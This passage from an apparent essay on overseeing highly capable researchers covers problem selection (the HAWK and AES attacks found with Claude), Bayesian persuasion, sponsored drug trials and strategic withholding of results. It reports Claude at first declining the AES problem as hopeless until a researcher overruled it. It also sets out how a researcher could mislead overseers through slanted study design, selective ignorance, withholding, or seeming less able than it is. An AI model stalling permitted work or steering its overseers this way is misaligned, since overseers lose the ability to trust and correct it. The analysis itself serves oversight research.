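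SQIsign would have been on the list too, at least for the first of these reasons. Still, there is no sign that Anthropic cared which scheme won. HAWK looked breakable and important, which is enough to explain the choice.

The choice of target is better documented for a second attack that Anthropic published the same day, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. At first Claude wouldn't work on the problem because it thought nobody could improve on the existing attacks. Later it wanted to switch to a different cipher. The researcher replied "no we don't want to change the targets", and several days later Claude had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If the researcher had given in, Anthropic might well have received a correct result about some other cipher. Claude had apparently made an honest mistake about how hard the problem was.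 But the researcher could overrule it only because its claim that AES was hopeless was easy to doubt. An overseer would find the same claim much harder to doubt if it came from someone who was clearly a better judge than the overseer.

The effort of checking results probably also affects which problems researchers choose. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right, because nobody can run it in full. The HAWK attack took far less work to check. An organisation short of checkers will be drawn to problems like HAWK, where a program can check the result, whether or not those problems most need solving.

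Anthropic said in July that it had begun to audit other schemes, and by December it was examining lattice standards that NIST had already adopted. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports a theoretical attack, again found by Claude, on the structured lattices behind two of these standards. Both standards remain secure for now. The imbalance in scrutiny was therefore at least partly temporary, but HAWK had been withdrawn more than four months earlier.

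### How a field becomes biased when nobody in it is

In the examples so far, a team picks its own problems. Philosophers of science have studied a less direct route, in which an outside funder picks the researchers. In the best-known model, from *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner argue that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. They thought the debate about industry funding had focused too much on whether scientists keep their integrity.

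In their model, scientists try to find out whether one treatment is better than another. They run experiments, share the results and revise their beliefs based on the evidence. All of them are honest, but they use different methods. One recruits younger patients, say, or measures a different outcome, so the same drug tends to look better in some laboratories than in others. A company then funds the scientists whose methods already favour its product, without asking them to change anything. The money lets them run more experiments, and because the field rewards productive scientists, their methods spread to newcomers.

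A simplified version with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose half the laboratories in a field use a method that makes the drug look better than it is, and nobody presses any scientist to reach a particular conclusion. The company's money lets each of these laboratories publish three times as much as each of the others, and each new generation of laboratories copies methods in proportion to the work published with them. The ratio of laboratories that use the favorable method to those that don't then triples every generation, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. After three generations, 96% of the field uses it.

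Holman and Bruner's medical example is a group of drugs that doctors gave to heart attack survivors. Survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A researcher who counted irregular heartbeats could get a favourable result quickly, while one who counted deaths needed a long and very large trial. Drug companies had good reason to support the researchers who counted irregular heartbeats, and doing so became the dominant way to test the drugs. Eventually the US government paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which counted deaths. The earlier studies were right that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but in the trial's 1991 report on two of the drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them had died, against 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

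One weakness of the model is that the company knows from the start which scientists suit it, whereas real companies have to guess. In a later model, published in the journal *Synthese* in 2023, the company watches each scientist's results and revises its estimate after every round, and it can still disrupt the consensus. Greater variety among the scientists makes it easier for the company to move the field to the wrong conclusion, even though variety is usually recommended as protection against shared mistakes. This is presumably because a varied field is more likely to include someone whose honest work favors the company.

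Both results come from simulations, which show that the mechanism can work but not how strong it is in any real field. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, tested something similar in a less simplified model, where the scientists also argue with one another. In one version, industry steers them towards experiments with a low expected value of information, meaning the results are unlikely to improve anyone's decision. Tobacco companies did something like this when they paid for research into other causes of lung disease. Schöppl concludes that industry influence is a plausible threat even under highly optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

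Enhanced researchers could select others or be selected themselves. Any who advise on grants or appointments would be in the company's position, and could favour colleagues whose sincere interests happened to suit them. If overseers rewarded enhanced researchers for the amount of checkable work they produced, the overseers would be applying the model's merit rule. Methods that produce checkable results quickly would then spread at the expense of slower ones, even if nobody intended it.

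### How fast can strong solvers move a field?

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. djbinder notes that mathematics is cumulative, so other people can now build on each of these theorems.

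A large part of the wave came from one list of problems, which OpenAI used for its October 2026 release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in the release, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model, and estimate that each cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Which problems moved forward seems to have depended mainly on what the model could do, but someone had first chosen the 4,000. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the solutions, so outsiders can't see how much effort went into any particular problem.

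Such results make neighbouring work easier, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which collected mathematicians' reactions from the first days, contains an example. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. Readers of those solutions now have two new examples of how to use the trick, while a method that nobody needed for any of the 372 gets no new examples.

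Lists of problems influenced what mathematicians worked on before AI could solve much. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, so Bloom had to decide which version made most sense. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier. Google and OpenAI later used Erdős problems to show what their models could do. Bloom wanted to clear away the obscure problems and see which hard ones were left. But by collecting the problems, he also made it much more likely that people, and then machines, would work on them instead of equally good ones that nobody had collected.

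Some mathematicians objected to the October release, and a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says that people widely mocked this sentence, and he imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. The reply is fair, since unrequested results are often the best ones. But the complaint is accurate about who chose the problems. In mathematics this is fairly harmless, because a neglected conjecture just stays open, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. Neglecting a safety problem can do more harm when people are about to build the technology it affects.

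### Will other researchers fill the gaps?

The obvious reply to all this is that science has many researchers. If one team ignores hydrogen, another can make its name there.

HAWK is good evidence for this reply. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. According to Qtonic Quantum, an unrelated researcher had drafted a weaker attack by July 17, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and different mathematics. Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted a third attack, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), on July 30, two days after Anthropic's announcement. The short gap suggests that they were already working on it before the announcement.

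Their result was weaker than Claude's, and we can estimate by how much. The amount of computation needed to break a scheme like HAWK depends mainly on the size β of the largest lattice problem the attacker has to solve. A standard rule of thumb, which Straznickas and Weis also use, is that solving it once takes 2^(0.292β) operations.

| Attack on HAWK-512 | β | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' original estimate | 452 | 2^132 |
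| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 385 | 2^112 |
| Straznickas and Weis, with Claude | 257 | 2^75 |

Without Claude, HAWK would probably have lost about 20 bits of security that summer instead of 57. Its designers might have withdrawn it anyway, since efficiency was its main attraction. Anthropic's choice of target affected the timing and size of the loss more than it affected HAWK's prospects.

Four conditions made this possible. Other people were nearly as capable as Claude at this task. They could see the gap because van Gent and Pulles had described it in print. Cryptographers win respect for breaking schemes. And NIST wasn't about to make its final choice, so a delay of a few weeks or months would have done no harm. Where all four conditions hold, a researcher achieves very little by avoiding a problem.

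The reply fails when only the enhanced can do the work. This was an assumption in the ministry example, but djbinder's count gives some idea of what it would mean in practice. Human mathematicians would have needed eight years to resolve 32 of those problems at their best previous pace of four a year, and more than thirty years at their average pace since 1992. These figures are rough because some of the problems may have been easier than their fame suggested. But if strong solvers had spent those six months on a different 32, ordinary mathematicians could not have solved the original 32 in time for a decision due within a few years.

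Ordinary researchers may not even try to fill the gaps that the enhanced team leaves. A breakthrough leaves a lot of easy, publishable work around it, and a sensible young scientist will choose that over the hard problem the team skipped, which widens the gap. Strong solvers can also scare people off. Terence Tao, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. That would make the gaps harder for others to see.

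A second enhanced team would help more if it chose different problems, but the attacks on HAWK suggest that it might not. Claude, GPT-5.6 and the two French mathematicians all produced attacks on that candidate in the same summer, probably for the same good public reasons. Competition made it nearly certain that somebody would weaken HAWK, but it did nothing to ensure that the other eight candidates received equal attention. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhanced researchers are likely to have similar tastes, and if they do, they would also choose the same problems.

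Overseers have one advantage, because people can often tell that a problem matters without being able to solve it. The ministry's engineers might well guess that hydrogen has the most room for improvement, and they could ask why the team keeps working on batteries. Mathematicians know the Riemann hypothesis is important, though nobody has proved it. This works for problems that someone has already stated. Ducas says that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction, because by then you know where you want to go. Hardly anybody could have complained that researchers weren't looking for a hidden symmetry in HAWK before someone pointed out that one would weaken it.

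## How can an honestly reported study be designed to favour one answer?

An overseer who sets the question must still let someone decide how to answer it. Most questions can be studied in many ways, and each tends to produce its own kind of mistake. A researcher can choose a study for the mistakes it tends to produce, run it properly and report whatever the result is. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It works even on people who apply the rule perfectly and know why the researcher chose the study.

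### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the chance of guilt is 0.3.

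The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. He must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows exactly what kind of investigation he ran. Real American law is similar, in that prosecutors have to disclose important evidence that favours the accused.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the prosecutor ran a perfect one, she would convict the guilty 30% and nobody else. But he can do better with an investigation that errs in only one direction. It comes back "guilty" for every guilty defendant, and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. With 100 defendants, it works like this:

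1. Thirty of them are guilty and 70 are innocent.
2. All 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" result.
3. So do 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30.
4. The judge sees 60 "guilty" results and knows that half are wrong. By Bayes's rule, the chance of guilt after such a result is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.
5. That is just enough, so she convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

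Convictions have doubled from 30% to 60%, and the prosecutor has reported every result truthfully. The example assumes that the judge convicts when she is exactly undecided, but if slightly fewer than 3/7 of innocent defendants got a "guilty" result, she would prefer to convict, and the conviction rate would still be almost 60%. She knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose this investigation to get convictions, but after a "guilty" result, acquitting is no better than convicting.

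No investigation could get the prosecutor a conviction rate above 60%. At least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, or she would do better to acquit them, and only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a persuader who could lie, withhold evidence or drop hints would gain no more against a rational audience than one who chooses an investigation and reports it honestly. The prosecutor therefore couldn't exceed 60% by those means either.

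The investigation leaves the judge no better or worse off. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times out of 100. After the investigation, she is right about the 40 people she acquits and the 30 guilty people she convicts, which is also 70. The study was honest and quite informative, but a perfect investigation would have made her right every time. Checking the study for correctness wouldn't help her, because repeating the investigation would give the same 60 results.

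### What limits the choice of study?

Before a study starts, the judge can list the beliefs she might hold afterwards and how likely she is to end up with each. The average of these beliefs, weighted by their chances, has to equal her starting belief. In the example she has a 40% chance of ending at 0 and a 60% chance of ending at 0.5, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, so for any set of final beliefs with the right average, there is a study that produces it.

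The prosecutor therefore can't raise the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt on average, but he can choose how it varies with the result of the investigation. To win as many convictions as possible, he designs the investigation so that she is certain of innocence when she acquits and only just sure enough of guilt when she convicts.

To find the best spread in other cases, one can draw a graph with the judge's belief in guilt along the bottom and the prosecutor's payoff up the side, counting 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. Here the graph is flat at 0, jumps to 1 when the belief reaches 0.5, and stays there. A string stretched tightly over the top from one end to the other would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top of the jump and then run level. Mathematicians call this line the concave envelope. Its height at the starting belief is the most the prosecutor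 can get, which is 0.6 at a belief of 0.3. He should aim for the beliefs on either side of 0.3 where the string touches the graph, which are 0 and 0.5. If the string touched the graph at the starting belief itself, he would gain nothing by investigating.

The gain is larger when the judge demands less evidence, so people who act on weak evidence are the easiest to steer. In this example, the share of defendants convicted is 0.3 divided by the probability of guilt she requires. A judge who required 0.75 would convict 40% of defendants, and one who required 0.95 would convict about 32%, barely more than the 30% who are guilty.

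A slanted study may not be the best choice when the decision has no threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale and adjusts it a little with every bit of evidence. If their interests are close enough, the lobbyist does best to pay for a study that reveals everything, and otherwise to pay for no study, so a slanted study is never the best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this fits poorly with real industry studies, which often do seem to favour the industry. They suggest that readers may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort the results afterwards, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in the example. Many decisions that rest on research do have a threshold, however, such as whether a regulator approves a drug or which single method of storing electricity a ministry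 chooses.

The judge could try to protect herself by doing some checking of her own, but the prosecutor can plan for it. If he hasn't, even a little extra evidence would help her after a "guilty" result, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, because that result leaves her exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Suppose she has a free alibi check that clears a third of innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. After the original investigation, it clears 10 of the 30 innocent people with a "guilty" result, and convictions fall from 60 to 50. A prosecutor who knows about the check can run a sloppier investigation that comes back "guilty" for 45 innocent people instead of 30. The check then clears 15 of them, leaving 30, so the judge is back to 60 convictions and 70 right verdicts. He can fully offset any check of this kind that clears no more than four-sevenths of innocent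 defendants. An overseer's modest independent checks may therefore achieve much less than they seem to if the researcher knows what they are.

### What if nobody sees which study was run?

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows how the prosecutor investigated. This is realistic for registered clinical trials, which they give as an especially clear case, because researchers must publish their design before they enrol anyone. It is less realistic for journalists, who protect their sources, or for a company's analysts, whom the company rarely watches at work. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, studies a researcher who learns in secret, as much or as little as they like and at no cost. The researcher then makes a claim, and someone such as an auditor or fact-checker can confirm only some claims.

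The overseer now seems much worse off, because she sees neither the study nor its result. In Escudé's model, the prosecutor would investigate in secret, and a certifier could confirm only that his evidence puts the chance of guilt at 0.5 or more. The prosecutor could also say nothing.

Suppose the judge expects the prosecutor to apply for a certificate only when the evidence reaches 0.8. He would get one for 37.5% of defendants. But if he secretly lowered his standard to 0.7, he would get one for about 43%, including a few more innocent people. The judge couldn't tell the difference and would convict them all. Since she can work this out, she can't go on believing that a certificate means 0.8. She can't believe it means 0.7 either, because he would gain by lowering his standard again. He stops gaining only at 0.5, because with any weaker evidence he would not get the certificate. So she correctly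 takes each certificate to mean the least that it could mean. If he says nothing, she correctly concludes that the defendant is innocent.

Escudé proves that this holds for a class of rules about what a researcher can claim. The result requires that the researcher can prove some news good enough to improve on what the overseer would do anyway, even if the overseer reads that proof as sceptically as possible. The overseer then always ends up believing exactly what the researcher believes, so the researcher can influence the overseer only by choosing what not to find out. An earlier, 2024 version of the paper describes such a researcher as remaining "selectively ignorant". If the researcher can't prove any such news, they can do no better than if they had done no research.

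The prosecutor is ignorant in this way. He knows that half of his 60 defendants are innocent, but he has deliberately avoided learning which half. If he had found out, he could no longer have got certificates for the innocent ones.

### Why better certificates can help the researcher

Escudé's results, applied to the prosecutor, suggest that an overseer who can verify more is not necessarily safer.

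| What the certifier can confirm | Convictions | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| A chance of guilt of at least 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| A chance of guilt of at least 0.75 | 40% | 90% |
| Certain guilt only | 30% | 100% |
| Any chance of guilt, exactly | 60% | 70% |

If the certifier can confirm nothing, the prosecutor is powerless, because the judge has no reason to believe him. Once the certifier can confirm a chance of 0.5, the prosecutor gets his 60% and the judge gains nothing. The most capable certifier, in the last row, can confirm everything the one in the row above can and much more, yet the judge does much worse with it than with that one.

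Certificates help the prosecutor because they let him use evidence that makes guilt exactly 50% likely. Nobody would take his word for that figure, so without a certificate he has no reason to build such cases. Escudé shows that researchers who can already prove something worth proving are never worse off when a certifier adds a new kind of certificate or a finer set of grades.

Researchers can lose from a new way to prove their results if they were already doing well without proof. One of Escudé's examples, with invented details, shows how. A foundation gives a project £3 million if its chance of success is at least 0.8, £2 million if the chance is between 0.4 and 0.8, and otherwise nothing. The project's chance is 0.5, so the researcher does no further work and collects £2 million. Then a laboratory starts certifying projects with a chance of at least 0.9. The foundation knows that the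 researcher could have applied, so it now treats the lack of a certificate as a sign of failure. The researcher has to try for the certificate and gets it with probability 0.5 / 0.9, or five times in nine. The average payment therefore falls from £2 million to about £1.67 million.

The overseer does best by certifying only conclusive evidence. Escudé proves that only this kind of arrangement makes the researcher find out and reveal the whole truth whatever their starting belief and preferences, as long as the researcher can gain by persuading the overseer. In the prosecutor's case, showing that a defendant is "probably guilty" no longer helps. He can win only by proving guilt, so to win as often as possible he has to identify every guilty defendant. Everyone he says nothing about must then be innocent, so the judge is right every time and convictions return to 30%.

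A proof checker is a certifier of this kind. It accepts only complete proofs, not promising arguments, so a researcher who wants people to believe a theorem gains nothing from being only partly sure that it is true. Replication is more like the certifiers who confirm intermediate evidence. It can establish that a drug lowered a symptom score by four points in a certain group of patients, but people then have to judge how much to conclude about the drug from that result. An overseer who accepts experiments as well as proofs gets far more useful research, but also returns some of the prosecutor's options to the researcher.

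Escudé's researcher can always get conclusive evidence, but real researchers often can't. If such evidence existed for only 10 of the 30 guilty defendants, a judge who accepted nothing else would convict those 10 and be right in 80 cases out of 100, which is still better than the 70 she gets right with the prosecutor's favourite study. If there were none for any defendant, she would learn nothing, and in medicine conclusive evidence is usually unavailable.

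### Whose drug wins?

Medicine also has the best-known example of sponsors getting the answers they would like. Heres, Davis, Maino and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia directly with one another. They searched the medical database MEDLINE up to September 2003 and added reports from conferences that members of their group had attended. They found 42 reports, 33 of them funded at least partly by drug companies. They did not rate one trial whose sponsor had no say in the data, or two reports that had no abstract.

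Two doctors then rated the abstracts of the remaining 30 without knowing who had paid. Heres and colleagues had replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. The doctors judged which drug came out better overall, and they agreed every time. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), including 19 of the 21 that had been peer reviewed. Trials of the same two drugs tended to reach opposite conclusions if different companies had paid for them, so one drug could beat a second, the second could beat a third, and the third could beat the first.

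Two members of the team who did know the sponsors read the full reports and looked for choices that could have tilted the results. They found plenty:

- **Dose.** By the mid-1990s, doctors had evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that larger doses brought more side effects without working better. Its manufacturer tested 2 to 6 milligrams, while several trials with other sponsors allowed up to 12. Researchers often capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was its most effective dose.
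- **Speed.** Patients have to build up slowly to a full dose of some drugs, while they can start others at full strength. In a short trial, the slower drug may barely have time to work.
- **Entry criteria.** Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several of its rivals entered trials. Some patients had presumably tried it already without success, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded them.
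- **Statistics.** Some researchers aimed to show only that the sponsor's drug was not inferior, and allowed themselves to conclude this if it achieved just over 60% of its rival's effect.

Heres and colleagues also question trials whose outcome is predictable from the start. A company whose drug causes little weight gain can compare its effect on weight with that of a drug notorious for causing weight gain. The result will be true but will teach hardly anyone anything. Researchers also often described the results that favoured the sponsor in detail and gave the others a brief sentence at the end. All these choices except the reporting would pass a correctness check.

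Heres and colleagues can't prove that any of these choices caused the results, because that would require running the trial again without the suspected bias. Most of the problems they found were subtle, and they don't accuse the sponsors of trying to mislead anyone. They also found that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. Among other remedies, they suggest asking the rival manufacturer what dose of its own drug it would recommend.

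### Do the numbers lean the same way as the abstracts?

Some of the same researchers later went back to the trials' numbers. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. Its main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was the change in patients' total score on a standard symptom scale. On that measure, the drugs formed a ranking instead of a circle, as olanzapine beat risperidone and both beat quetiapine.

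This ranking stayed the same when the researchers left out the trials that companies had sponsored. Two trials paid for by the manufacturer of aripiprazole had found that olanzapine worked better. Sponsorship made a detectable difference only in the comparison between clozapine and risperidone, where it changed the result by about six points on the scale. These drugs beat a placebo by about ten points on average. The researchers explain this by saying that companies had highlighted the benefits of their own drugs in the abstracts, and that taking the same measure from every trial removes this effect. If they are right, much of the 90% came from the way the trials were written up and less from their design.

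That is a good reply, but it doesn't fully rule out bias in the designs. As the researchers say, their test for the effect of sponsorship had little statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate one. Pooling can also cancel out mistakes that differ from trial to trial, but it can't correct a dose that nearly every trial sets too low. The researchers believe, based on earlier trials, that clozapine is more effective than the other drugs, yet 20 of the 22 studies in their analysis failed to find this. They think the most likely reason is that most of the studies used too little of it. Five gave less than about 210 milligrams a day, whereas two trials that had established its advantage over older drugs averaged more than 500. In the two comparisons with risperidone where the average dose was above 400 milligrams, clozapine did better by 6.6 points.

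More recent evidence suggests that trials' numerical results also favour their sponsors. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. The trials' observable characteristics don't explain the gap, but publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, plays an important part. This makes it less likely that sponsors get favourable results mainly through their choice of doses and entry criteria, though they could still do so through details that nobody recorded.

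The antipsychotic trials are strong evidence that sponsors of honest-looking research tend to get favourable conclusions, but weaker evidence that study design is the reason. Design probably accounts for much less of the effect than the 90% suggests, although the clozapine doses show that a single design choice can matter more than most of the differences between these drugs.

### What would the judge need to know?

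Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge can't do worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor. That guarantee depends on her knowing that 30% of defendants are guilty. Suppose the true figure is 15% and only the prosecutor knows it. He runs the same investigation, with the same error rates, and describes it accurately. Out of 100 defendants, all 15 guilty ones get a "guilty" result, and so do about 36 of the 85 innocent ones. The judge still thinks that each "guilty" result makes guilt an even bet, so she convicts all 51. The honest study has made her decisions worse, because she is right about 64 times out of 100 and would have been right 85 times if she had acquitted everyone. An enhanced researcher might often be in this prosecutor's position, since they would probably be better than the overseer at guessing the answer before a study begins.

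Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, study researchers who know something in advance that the person judging their work doesn't. A researcher may know where a treatment works best, for example, and run the trial there. They cite Allcott's work on 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme that a company ran with local utilities across the United States. More than 8 million people took part, but the early trials tended to be in places where the programme worked especially well, and the effect shrank as the programme expanded. Each trial could be right about its own area, yet anyone who relied on the early ones would have overestimated the effect in the rest of the country.

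This kind of private knowledge doesn't always hurt the person judging the work. In Di Tillio and colleagues' simplified model, a judge who is hard to convince loses when the researcher handpicks the sample, but can gain when the researcher uses private knowledge to decide who in the sample gets the treatment, because this can make the comparison between the two groups less noisy. A judge who is easy to convince can gain from a handpicked sample, since a treatment that fails even there must be very bad. The model assumes that the judge knows what the researcher is doing and corrects for it.

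Real researchers have less control over errors than the prosecutor. He can order an investigation that wrongly points to exactly 3/7 of the innocent, but researchers can't choose a laboratory test's error rate. They can make good evidence less precise, for example by using a smaller sample, but they have limited control over which mistakes this produces. Their gains should therefore usually fall short of the theoretical maximum. An enhanced researcher would presumably get closer to it, because they would know of more possible studies than anyone else in the field.

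The judge also has to use Bayes's rule to interpret the result. If she took a "guilty" result as proof of guilt, the prosecutor could use an investigation that came back "guilty" for everybody, and she would convict all 100. Readers of medical research often come closer to taking results at face value than to applying Bayes's rule, because many of them have time only for the abstract. To interpret a result properly, they need to know how often the study would have come out the same way if the opposite were true. They can look this up for a familiar blood test, but for a new kind of study, the researcher who designed it may be the person best placed to tell them.

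## What can be achieved by holding back true results?

A researcher who has already run the studies can still choose which results to report. Two economists argued in 1981 that withholding results gains the researcher nothing, because a sensible overseer will assume the worst about whatever is missing. Their argument is valid, but it applies only when the overseer knows things about the researcher that overseers often don't.

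### Why silence ought to give everything away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but may be vague or say nothing. If the label promises "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think like this gains nothing by withholding the true number.

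The same thing happens with research results. Suppose a researcher has rated a new flood barrier from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent), and all five ratings were equally likely. The city can verify any rating it sees, and it spends more on the barrier the higher it expects the rating to be. The researcher wants it to spend as much as possible. If nobody ever disclosed a rating, the city would treat every barrier as a 3, the average. But that can't last:

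1. A researcher with a 5 does better by showing it. The ratings that remain hidden are then 1 to 4, which average 2.5.
2. A researcher with a 4 now does better by showing it too. The hidden ratings are 1 to 3, and the average falls to 2.
3. A researcher with a 3 shows it, which leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5.
4. A researcher with a 2 shows it, so the city can take silence to mean a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. No other outcome is stable, because if two or more ratings stayed hidden, the city would value each at their average, and the researcher with the highest would gain by revealing it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Few overseers could verify that statement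 from anyone, let alone from someone much cleverer than they are.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer, who knows this, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled, but a lot of information is lost. Suppose a researcher tries a treatment on 20 patients and the overseer can check three cases. If the treatment works for half of all patients, the researcher will almost always have three successes to show. If it works for only 30%, the researcher will still have them 96% of the time, so seeing three successes barely helps the overseer tell the better treatment from the worse one. If the overseer had picked the three patients at random, all three would have been successes 12.5% of the time with the better treatment and 2.7% with the worse one.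 Enhanced researchers could easily produce more than people have time to check, so overseers may usually be in this buyer's position.

### When the researcher may have nothing to report

Company managers often withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price, even when publishing them wouldn't affect future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) set out to explain why. In the explanation that later economists built on, shareholders can't tell whether a manager has any news. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look like one with no news, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) describe in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*.

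Suppose 100 researchers are each working on a different flood barrier, and only half have a rating so far. Ten have a 1, ten have a 2, and so on up to 5. If those with a 1 or a 2 hide their ratings, the city sees no rating for 70 barriers. The 50 unrated barriers average 3 and the 20 with hidden ratings average 1.5, so the 70 together average 180/70, or about 2.57. If the city values each of the 70 at that average, a researcher with a 2 gains by hiding it and one with a 3 doesn't, so this outcome is stable. The city is right on average, but it spends too much on the barriers with hidden ratings and too little on the unrated ones.

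The less likely it is that a researcher has nothing to report, the less they can gain by staying silent:

| Chance that a researcher has a rating | Ratings they hide | Value the city puts on silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 80% | 1 and 2 | 2.08 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100% | None, or only 1 | 1.00 |

Unravelling also fails if the city doesn't know what the researcher wants. Suppose every researcher has a rating, but half want their barrier built and half want it stopped, and the city can't tell them apart. The first group hides 1s and 2s, and the second hides 4s and 5s. The hidden ratings average 3, so no researcher gains by changing what they hide, and 40% of the ratings stay hidden even though the city knows they all exist. An overseer may well face the same problem with an enhanced researcher, whose aims could be hard to guess.

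Good intentions don't entirely prevent withholding. Hummel and colleagues find that a manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests mostly match the investors' discloses the extremely bad news and withholds the moderately bad, as long as investors can't tell whether there is any news. A mostly well-meaning researcher might likewise report a disastrous result at once but withhold a disappointing one.

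### Should overseers be more suspicious of abler researchers?

The surer the city in the table is that researchers have ratings, the less it trusts them when they stay silent. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves a general version of this for evidence of any complexity. For example, a prosecutor may have DNA evidence, witnesses, both or neither. A prosecutor with both can leave out the DNA and appear to have only witnesses, but a prosecutor with only witnesses can't appear to have both.

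Suppose two jurors have different beliefs, f and g, about what evidence the prosecutor has. Rappoport says that f has "more evidence" than g if

f(t) / f(t′) ≥ g(t) / g(t′)

whenever a prosecutor with evidence t could pass for one with evidence t′. The juror with belief f thinks it relatively more likely that the prosecutor is the better-equipped of the two. Rappoport proves that this juror never responds more favourably to what the prosecutor presents, whatever the jurors' preferences, provided that both have the same ones. The converse holds too, at least when both jurors consider the same kinds of evidence possible. Prosecutors would therefore always like jurors to think they have less evidence. This fits the "CSI effect", a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

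Where several outcomes are stable, Rappoport makes the generous assumption that the one best for the juror occurs. The theorem also covers only what jurors believe, so a prosecutor who really has more evidence may still win more cases overall, even if jurors are more sceptical of each presentation.

If the theorem carries over to research, an overseer should discount an incomplete report from an enhanced researcher more heavily than the same report from anyone else. Four favourable experiments are decent evidence from a laboratory that could run only four, but much weaker evidence from someone who could have run hundreds. If everyone is sure that the researcher could settle a question in an afternoon, failing to answer it is almost as revealing as admitting that the answer is unfavourable. Greater ability therefore makes some kinds of withholding harder, though it also gives researchers a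 reason to seem less able than they are.

But the city can be too suspicious. Suppose it believes that 99% of researchers have ratings when only half do. It then values each silent barrier at 1.10, so among researchers with ratings, only those with a 1 stay quiet. The 60 silent barriers actually average 2.67, and the city will abandon many good ones that nobody had rated. An overseer who couldn't do the research has little basis for judging whether the share with ratings is 50% or 99%.

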